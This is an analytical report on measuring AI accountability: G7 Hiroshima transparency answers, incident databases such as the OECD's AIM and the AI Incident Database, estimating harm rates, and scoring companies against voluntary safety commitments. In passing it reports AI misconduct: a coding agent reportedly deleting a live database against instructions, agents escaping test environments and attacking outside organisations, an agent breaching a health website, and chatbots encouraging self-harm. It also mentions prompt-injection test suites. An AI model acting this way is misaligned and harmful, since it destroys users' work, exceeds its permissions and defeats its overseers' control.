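The second row contains the best evidence, because METR and Apollo are independent of OpenAI and would probably object if it invented tests in their name. Their confirmation would establish that the tests took place, but not that METR and Apollo tested every important model, had enough time, or saw the version OpenAI released. OpenAI gave o1 and GPT-4o as examples, and its answer does not commit it to the same testing for the next model.

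It is also hard to tell whether such an answer has changed since 2025, because the questions have changed. Version 2.0 has a box for independent red teaming and a yes-or-no question about whether any national AI safety or security institute is involved, with no request for names. If a company listed METR as a tester in 2025 and only ticked the box in 2026, METR might have stopped testing its models or the company might simply have filled in the form as instructed, and a reader would have to ask METR to find out which.

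The answer to the yes-or-no question about national institutes can also leave out which models were tested and by which institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. A company in that position could still truthfully answer "yes" if an institute had tested one of its other models, or if another country's institute had tested the new one.

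Unlike OpenAI's report, Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers each of the 2025 questions on outside testing by directing readers to the section "Internal and External Risk Assessments" of the Transparency Hub on its website. Most of its other answers are similar. This was within the rules, since the OECD checks that a question has an answer and that links work. Readers who follow the directions may well find more than a questionnaire would have held, and Anthropic avoids maintaining the same text in two places.

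The drawback is that Anthropic can change the linked text at any time. Many of its answers refer to the part of the hub called *Voluntary Commitments*, and two copies of that text already differ. One mentions that Anthropic regularly updates "our detection methods, including classifiers", while the other mentions only "our classifiers", which are programs that sort text, for example into harmful and harmless. One of the copies also lists an additional commitment, to the Trusted Tech Alliance. These changes are harmless, but they show that when an answer is a link, the OECD's copy does not preserve what Anthropic was saying about its practices in April 2025. A reader would need an archived version of the hub from that month.

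Anthropic answered a few questions directly. It stated, for example, that all staff learn about its main safety policy when they join and receive security and privacy training every year. These claims name specific practices and cover all staff, so a single employee who had missed the training could contradict them.

### Whether the framework should ask for more

Supporters of the framework can reply that its critics expect it to do something it wasn't designed to do. Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, described the aim in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) as making risk measures transparent and comparable and spreading good practices. Bogen and colleagues also accept that the framework's designers wanted to document and compare organisations' practices, not to evaluate whether those practices work.

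The framework seems to have been worthwhile as a way for companies to learn. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. A small company can also read how Microsoft organises its safety reviews and adopt whatever fits. Companies can get these benefits without an auditor, although one that copies a practice from another company's report would presumably want to know that the practice is real.

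The defence is less convincing on comparison. The OECD (2026) promised "comparable information" on companies' practices when it launched the new version. The first reports often failed to provide it because companies had interpreted the questions differently. Tick boxes and separate roles should help. Bogen and colleagues also recommended letting visitors browse reports by size or type of organisation, but the OECD's site still offers only keyword, country and reporting period. Beyond an exchange of ideas, the G7 wanted the OECD to monitor whether companies that adopted the code were applying it, and companies' unchecked answers are weak evidence that they are.

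A more practical argument against ranking is that companies take part voluntarily and can stop. Participants told the OECD that they strongly objected to ranking because it might discourage companies from taking part and penalise honesty, since a company that admitted to a weakness could rank below one that concealed it. That objection is fair as long as the ranking relies on what companies say about themselves, but the problem would shrink if somebody checked the answers, because concealing a weakness would be riskier. Companies that expect to rank badly also have a reason to oppose ranking, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that some may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

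Nobody has tested how many participants stricter questions would drive away. The extra work would probably deter small firms most, and Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail could put them off. They suggest a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations that would struggle with the full one. Paperwork is a less plausible obstacle for the largest developers. Version 2.0 was meant to be easier, and 19 organisations that had not reported in 2025 did so in 2026, but Meta and xAI were not among them. The new form has an optional question about the staff time and money organisations spend on compliance, and the answers may eventually give a better idea of the burden.

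Bogen and colleagues also propose a change that would add little work. Organisations would mark which parts of their report had been independently audited, and state who did the audit, when, and what they found. Readers could then see which answers had some outside support and which relied on the company's word. Companies could take part without commissioning an audit and would leave the section blank, though they might be reluctant to do so if a competitor had filled it in.

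Version 2.0 has no question about whether an auditor has checked an answer in the report. It mentions independent auditors only as people with whom a company might collaborate or share incident reports.

The mark would be another self-report unless the auditor confirmed it, so the OECD would at least need to publish the auditor's name, and preferably a link to the auditor's own statement. It would also need to say what the auditor had examined. Anthropic, for example, reports that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate might support an answer about who is responsible for risk, but not one about which models outsiders had tested before release.

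## What incident databases record

Governments and companies choose what to tell the OECD about themselves, but incident databases rely mainly on journalists, so a company cannot keep a harm out of them by not disclosing it. However, the databases can include only what somebody noticed and published, and software or editors must then decide what each story describes.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) had about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. AIM tracks press coverage of AI harm, so the subtitle on its home page, "Automated media discourse monitor", describes it better than its name does.

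### How AIM turns news into entries

The news comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. The OECD describes five steps:

1. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI concepts, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
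2. Language models read a summary of each event. A small one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify each article about the event from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, AIM drops the event.
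4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and who was affected. It works from three articles in different outlets, which AIM picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. AIM converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries whose numbers are most similar. If o3-mini decides that none of them covers the same event, AIM creates a new entry.

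The OECD does not say that anyone reads entries before they are published, and it does not independently verify the information in them. The vote in step 3 can correct a misleading summary, but it tests only whether the articles describe harm and does not confirm that the harm happened. Newspapers often reprint the same agency story, so ten articles that agree may all depend on one reporter.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) runs every day on events that are one to four days old. The OECD acknowledges that an article published later is likely to become a separate event. Stories about AI harm can last for months, through complaints, lawsuits and official inquiries. In AIM's November 2026 list, an incident dated 10 November concerns Australia's decision to create an AI regulator, but the harm behind it, an OpenAI agent's breach of a health department website, happened in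 June. Anyone who counts entries by month would put that harm in November, and might count it again under an earlier month.

The grouping step can fail within the four days too. Two entries from 4 December 2026 describe what looks like the same fall in Bitcoin's price to below $50,000, and both give the cause as investors' fear that AI will break the cryptography that protects it. An entry from 5 December combines a Samsung robot, Chinese proposals on emotional attachment to robots, and military robots from a Chinese arms company.

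The OECD's description of the method did not change between September 2025 and early December 2026, but the method probably did. Each entry has a machine-written explanation of its label, and recent explanations mention the categories "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which the description does not include. The description also gives two figures for AIM's daily output, around 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. The list grew by about 725 entries in the 24 days after 12 November 2026, or about 30 a day, so the lower figure is probably out of date.

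Changes like these can raise or lower the count even when the amount of harm stays the same. The OECD made a large change in November 2024, when it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabelling earlier entries to match, and comparisons across that date are unreliable until it finishes.

### Databases with human editors

Contributors send the AI Incident Database (AIID) reports, mostly news articles but also academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide which incident each report belongs to. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submitted articles they had happened to read, so the database's coverage depends heavily on the reading habits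 of a small group.

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An allegation is therefore enough for an event to count as an incident. Near misses also count, whereas the OECD would call them hazards.

The AIID grows much more slowly than AIM. It added 109 incidents from February to April 2026, slightly more than one a day. Some were older incidents that its editor found while searching Balkan and other south-east European news for cases the database had missed (AI Incident Database, 2026). From May to 21 September it added at least 227 more, about 1.6 a day. The counts alone don't show whether AI caused more harm that summer or the editors found more of it.

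AIAAIC is another hand-curated collection. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. An AIAAIC entry may therefore record a public dispute in which nobody has established any harm.

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the software company Anaconda, built a registry of failures involving AI agents. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged 115 duplicates to leave 487 records. Each record needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation that established the event, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent. Kumar and colleagues state that a link and a quotation show what a source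 reported, and that they did not reproduce the failures themselves.

| Database | What an entry represents | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | An incident or hazard in the news | Language models |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near miss | Human editors |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Human editors |
| Agent Incident Registry | A failure, attack or demonstrated weakness involving an AI agent | Human reviewers, who require a link and a quotation |

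### What one entry establishes

An entry is good evidence that a news outlet published a story. How strongly it supports the claim that the harm happened, or that an AI system contributed to it, depends on what the journalist knew. One AIM entry from November 2026 concerns a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid in Britain. A court convicted him, and few other recent entries have evidence that strong.

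Many AIM entries do not describe harm. Of the 20 newest in early December 2026, 12 were listed as hazards. They included warnings from the head of MI6 and from Bill Gates, Tesla's plans for driverless cars, and a $10 million fund from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to prepare for AI threats to encryption. Six of the 12 were about AI threats to encryption. A speech about dangerous events is not itself a hazard under the OECD's definition, and Binance's fund is meant to make harm less likely. Hazards made up more than a third of AIM's entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted them in 2026.

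The label "incident" also does not always mean that AI did harm. On 5 December AIM listed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident. A fraudster had used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man for money, but bank staff and police stopped the payment. According to the machine-written explanation, "the harm was narrowly averted", which makes the event a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definitions. Another entry, about American officials who allegedly obstructed investigations into chip smuggling, became an incident because the language model classified Nvidia's chips as AI systems.

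Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count can shrink once people read the entries. They wanted to know how often chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and 2025. They filtered AIM for American incidents that involved chatbots or generated content and resulted in death, injury or psychological harm, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates, and others were articles about how chatbots tend to respond to people in distress rather than reports of a single event. Removing these left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The three 2025 cases counted as four harms, presumably because one was a murder-suicide.

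Judging by the raw matches, the problem grew almost tenfold in a year. But the checked cases went from one to three, which is too few to show a trend.

The same search of the AIID found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories. The AIID had about a tenth as many entries as AIM but twice as many separate cases for 2025. One of Mengesha's co-authors works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AIID, but anyone can repeat the search. The comparison with AIM is approximate, because the AIID cases included suicidal thoughts and the paper is inconsistent about whether a language model or a person picked out the AIM matches.

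A language model also estimated that the 12 AIID entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two composite stories, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. If no one had read the entries, the company's statistic could have been mistaken for tens of thousands of recorded harms.

### Why counts are not rates

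Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. This rise alone does not show that AI became more dangerous, because more people were also using it. Incidents could have become rarer per user while the total went up. During 2024 alone, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million to 300 million, though the two increases are not directly comparable because many AIID incidents have nothing to do with chatbots.

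The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database*

Exposure is how much opportunity there was for harm to occur, such as the number of users, conversations or miles driven. If use triples and nothing else changes, the count of recorded incidents triples. If a famous lawsuit makes journalists twice as likely to report a chatbot's bad advice, the count doubles even though the chatbots behave as before. A rising count can therefore mean more use, more dangerous systems or more press attention, and these call for different responses.

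Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, starting with a question precise enough that cases can be counted. The question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For self-harm, they asked in how many conversations AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, out of all conversations in which American users sought support on the subject. They compared 2024 with 2025.

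They could not get the answer from any database, so they estimated it from other sources. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that about 18% were American, and scaled up the result using ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites. By this estimate, the number of Americans using any chatbot each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to all chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

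The estimate of how many of those conversations went badly is based on OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave "undesired" responses. It puts the share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
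| Harmful conversations per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds, but the chance that any one conversation was harmful fell by almost half. The paper prints the division behind the second figure upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, when 3/1.7 is about 1.8, but its conclusion is correct. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure rises while harm per exposure falls. Their other categories are "escalating" (both rise), "concentrating" (fewer people face a greater risk) and "receding" (both fall).

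The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's account of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to the whole industry. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back. The 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% they started with, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of the year. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its newer models were better.

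That extension assumes that users of Gemini or Character.AI raise the subject as often as ChatGPT's users do and get equally good answers. Google had published no comparable figure by May 2026. Character.AI's chatbots play characters, and such products tend to agree with their users. It is also popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. OpenAI's percentages came from conversations it described as "challenging", so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. OpenAI published no percentages for models before GPT-4o. Models can also respond worse as a conversation gets longer.

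"Harmful" here means that the chatbot responded badly. Nobody knows how many of the users in those 4 million conversations then hurt themselves.

To show how uncertain the result was, Mengesha and colleagues ran many simulations in which each harm estimate could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% was inconclusive. The error ranges were rough guesses, so the weights are less precise than their decimals suggest.

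The paper's example of driverless cars shows that better data make a large difference. Since 2021 the American road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. It recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving damage to property. Over the same period the distance driven rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about nine incidents per million miles to about five and a half. The paper gave "mitigating" a weight of 91% in this case. The incident count is much more reliable than one based on news, although the same crash can generate several reports. The mileage is less reliable, because researchers have to find it outside the crash reports. It comes from an industry association and from milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo, with estimates to fill the gaps.

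Researchers often cannot find the data they need to turn incident counts into rates. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether facial recognition was leading to more wrongful arrests per use, because nobody systematically records how many searches American state and local police run. They also gave up on assessing AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms, because attackers do not announce themselves and victims seldom report failed attacks.

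### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD tries to allow for growing interest in AI by dividing the number of incidents by that of all AI-related events in the news. At a conference in Singapore in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but this share remained stable. By November, the OECD stated on AIM's home page that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The two statements could describe different periods, or relabelling old entries may have changed the trend.

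If newspapers print more about AI of every kind, incidents will rise in number but not as a share of AI news. A stable share therefore suggests that general interest in AI explains much of the increase. The share cannot show whether AI is becoming safer, because it is measured against news about AI, not use of AI. A year full of product launches and stock market stories would lower the share even if AI harmed as many people as before. The share would also fall if editors grew tired of deepfake stories, even if the deepfakes continued.

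The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published on 16 February 2026, sorts the reports in AIM into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and describes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. Because these are shares of a total, a surge of stories about deepfakes would reduce the share for privacy even if journalists reported as many privacy violations as before. The paper therefore shows what the press was covering, and a government could not rely on it to decide which harms were getting worse.

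### What never reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record has to exist and survive, and it has to reach somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If each filter let through half the harms that reached it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they differ between kinds of harm. If a chatbot shocks an American user who posts the exchange online, the incident will probably get through. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Those people may never learn why a bank turned them down.

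Language is a smaller problem for AIM than for a database that depends on English-speaking contributors. Its entries from one week in December 2026 included events in Hungary, Vietnam, Taiwan, Brazil and South Korea. But AIM can find only what local journalists report and Event Registry collects, so a country with a weak or censored press may appear to have few incidents. The AIID's searches in the Balkans show that events can be reported in the news for some time before anyone adds them to a database.

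Any system that counts events will record slow harms poorly. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of AIID incidents, states that it does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI. Job losses appear in AIM only when somebody announces a number. In November 2026, AIM listed 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard. A firm that gradually stopped hiring would probably not appear.

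Victims may also stay silent. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys of American consumer fraud from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Those surveys predate AI-generated scams, but embarrassment is probably at least as common among victims now.

Other events happen inside companies, where journalists can't see them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). A database built from news could include those incidents only after OpenAI or someone else made them public. A company that publishes its failures can therefore look worse in these databases than one that conceals them.

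The OECD plans to accept incident reports directly, following the 29 criteria in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions as sources. In early December 2026 it still described the submission process as under development. Court rulings would strengthen the evidence for individual entries. Direct submissions could reveal events that never made the news, but they would need more checking than news reports because no journalist would have looked at them first.

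Even a large, well-run voluntary reporting system would not produce incident rates. NASA runs one for aviation safety problems. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA merges multiple reports of the same event into one, and states that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend. Aviation has good records of how many flights take off, so the main obstacle is that nobody knows what share of incidents people report, or whether that share is changing. For most uses of AI, both the amount of use and the share of incidents reported are unknown.

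Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%) in Kumar and colleagues' registry, but they caution that this does not mean agents cause harm 38% of the time. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws. The 38% therefore mainly reflects how many of each kind the registry contains. Among the records in which generative AI agents acted, harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents and 8% of those involving simple assistants. The mix of demonstrations and real events also differed sharply between these two groups, so the difference in harm may not be due to autonomy.

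### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented entry can disprove a claim that something never happens. Kumar and colleagues describe a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. If a company claimed that its agents reliably follow such instructions, a similar case involving one of its own agents would be strong evidence against the claim.

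Entries also give a minimum count of recorded cases once a person has read them, removed duplicates and confirmed that each describes a separate harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts will usually give a reasonable lower bound, because so much harm goes unreported. That is probably right for harmful conversations, which they estimate number in the millions, but it is risky to assume for rarer events. AIM's 77 matches would badly overstate the minimum number of people who died or hurt themselves, since only four harms remained after checking. Even then, some of the evidence consists of lawsuits, which allege but do not prove that a chatbot contributed to a death.

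Researchers can also use entries to find gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The registry lists 12 parts of a system where a failure can begin, and InjecAgent covered three of them. The registry also had 92 records of failures that no attacker had triggered, a kind that InjecAgent does not test. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a customer's files by mistake. This comparison works even if the registry is incomplete, because one real failure of a kind that the tests leave out is enough to reveal a gap.

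An entry gives an investigator a date, a product and links to the original reports, which is often enough to know whom to question and which records to request. One of AIM's entries for 4 December 2026 concerns the European Commission's preparations to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies reported that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations. News stories can alert the Commission to those attacks, but its investigators will need the companies' own logs to establish what the agents did.

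## Scoring companies against their promises from public documents

Incident records may show that a company broke a promise, but only after something has gone wrong. Researchers can also start with the promise and look for evidence that the company has kept it. Unlike the Commission's investigators, they cannot demand the company's logs, so they rely on what it has published.

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess from public documents whether the companies had kept their commitments.

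### How the scoring works

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. They collected each company's blog posts, policies, research papers and system cards, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They counted only what the company had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

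Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the other 117. Most of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments and from uneven documentation. Because the scoring depends so much on judgement, a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

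The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, including by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point on this indicator, a company had to state publicly that only staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Limits on access to code or data did not count.

| Company | What the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
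| OpenAI | A description of AccessManager, a service that controls staff access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Google | A statement that only necessary personnel have access, for business purposes | 1 |
| Anthropic | A policy that discusses access management tools but does not specifically mention limits on access to weights | 0 |
| Cohere | A statement that only employees who need them for their role can use cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools" | 0 |
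| Adobe | Nothing relevant | 0 |
| Palantir | No sign that it develops frontier models, so it got the point by default | 1 |

OpenAI received the point based on its own description. Nobody outside the company examined AccessManager's settings or counted the employees who could copy the weights. The score shows that OpenAI made the claim, and naming the system is some evidence that the measure exists. The score cannot show whether staff follow the rules or whether the system would prevent theft of the weights.

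Anthropic's zero is just as limited. On a neighbouring indicator, the company earned a point for saying it was protecting its weights by introducing two-party controls, which stop an employee from acting alone. A company with such controls probably also restricts who can use the weights, but the researchers did not find a statement of this.

Giving Google the point looks generous by comparison. The recorded reason for the score does not mention model weights, and the source is a document about how Google protects its production services. Cohere lost the point for a similarly general statement.

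### What the scores show

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%).

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label or watermark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
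| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |

For model weights, the paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, but the scores in its tables average 23%. They differ because Palantir gets all three points by default in the tables, while the text lists it among the companies with none. Without those three points, the companies earned 8 of a possible 48, or 17%. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way.

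Default points matter more among the highest-scoring companies. Companies whose flagship models do not generate audio or images received full marks for watermarking, so four of Anthropic's 24 points are for a promise that did not apply to its products. Every company also earned a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership alone was enough to earn two of the 30 points, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence of sharing information. That explains at most 7 percentage points of the 34-percentage-point gap between the groups.

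A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without disclosing it.

A zero on public reporting is much closer to a broken promise. The companies agreed to publish the results of the adversarial tests they use to judge whether a model is fit for release. Amazon and Google described such tests of their flagship models without giving the results, and scored zero. Because they had promised to publish the results, the remaining doubts are whether the researchers missed a document and whether the promise covered those models. As originally written, the promise applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

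Searches miss some information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI agent search separately for information about six companies on 100 indicators. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found information that the agent had missed on eight. Wang and colleagues also combined manual and automated searches, which should have reduced false zeros, but some probably remain.

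A company can also earn a point for a promise that its other conduct undermines, because Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps without subtracting points for contrary ones. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as they note, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

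### Published claims that outsiders cannot check

Even when a company publishes a claim, outsiders may be unable to test it. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. It used a six-field rubric designed to measure whether somebody else could reproduce the claim. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

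The most common faults were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and no access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. Suppose a company states that its model "refuses 99% of harmful requests". The wording is ambiguous if the company does not define a harmful request or say whether a refusal followed by a partial answer counts. The description is incomplete if it leaves out how many times the testers tried each request. If the company keeps the requests private, an outsider cannot run the same test, even if the company describes it fully.

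The other 79% of claims may well be true. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few to show how much of what AI companies publish can be checked.

A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar problem. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford's testing project. About 38% of the claims were well supported and 20% had no substantiation, with the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26% well supported and 28% unsubstantiated. The two audits used different scales and documents, so the gap between 21% and 38% does not mean their findings conflict.

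The Transparency Index now counts a company's test as reproducible only if the company has released the code and prompts. Companies published plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the skill being tested, so without this disclosure even results that an outsider can reproduce exactly are open to doubt.

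Published results can also be hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses five indicators to assess what three developers disclose about whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. The assessment draws on the developers' system cards and research. Anthropic defines some of the measures differently from other developers, so readers cannot easily compare its scores with theirs. The paper recommends repeating the assessment with deeper access than public documents allow.

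### How the indexes treat silence

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once. Two other projects score them repeatedly, and each handles missing information in its own way.

The Transparency Index has appeared three times since 2023, most recently in December 2025. For the latest edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on themselves against 100 indicators, such as the sources of their training data and whether outsiders had tested a model before release. Seven did so, down from 14 the year before. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public sources and wrote the report itself. The rest received no score, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had declined to take part. A company can therefore avoid a low score by not reporting, unless the team considers it important enough to research anyway.

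A company can also earn a point by explaining why information is missing. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used because it rents computers from a cloud provider gets the point if it says so and names the provider. This sensibly separates companies that lack the information from those that withhold it, a distinction lost in the zeros Wang and colleagues assign.

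The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may reflect harder questions, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

When a company publishes nothing on an indicator, it often has information it could easily disclose. The best evidence comes from the 2024 edition, when the team first asked companies to write their own reports. The companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. In the previous edition, which made no such request, the team would have had to mark that information as missing.

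The other repeated scoring exercise is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, and could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also used press investigations, which can reveal things companies would rather not publish.

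It sent the companies a survey about matters they seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and how they use their models internally. Five of the nine replied. Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't reply loses some credit directly and also leaves the experts with less evidence for other indicators. xAI did not submit answers for the first time since the first edition, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The published grades do not show how much of that drop was due to not answering.

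The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, and that it "must assume official reports are truthful". Some of its indicators also measure agreement with a policy position, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, or whether it has submitted a Hiroshima report.

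The index also tracks the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They pledged to develop frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks, and to be sufficiently transparent with outsiders. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed. Two years later, the Chinese developer Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai) still had no published framework, and the institute urged another signatory, Mistral, to publish a full one. The lack of a published framework is fairly strong evidence of a broken promise, because a framework that no outsider can read would hardly satisfy the pledge of transparency.

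For companies that have frameworks, the Future of Life Institute adapted indicators from SaferAI, a research non-profit that publishes its own ratings of these frameworks. The indicators include whether a company has set measurable limits and who has the power to enforce them. They assess the quality of the written policy, not whether the company follows it.

A company can also weaken its framework and still meet its pledge to have one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Someone who read only the current frameworks would find no broken promise, because each company had already changed its promise.

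### Whether the scorings agree

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Middle group | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Middle group | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Middle group | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31, in the middle group | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Middle group | F |
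| Mistral | Did not sign | Bottom group | F |
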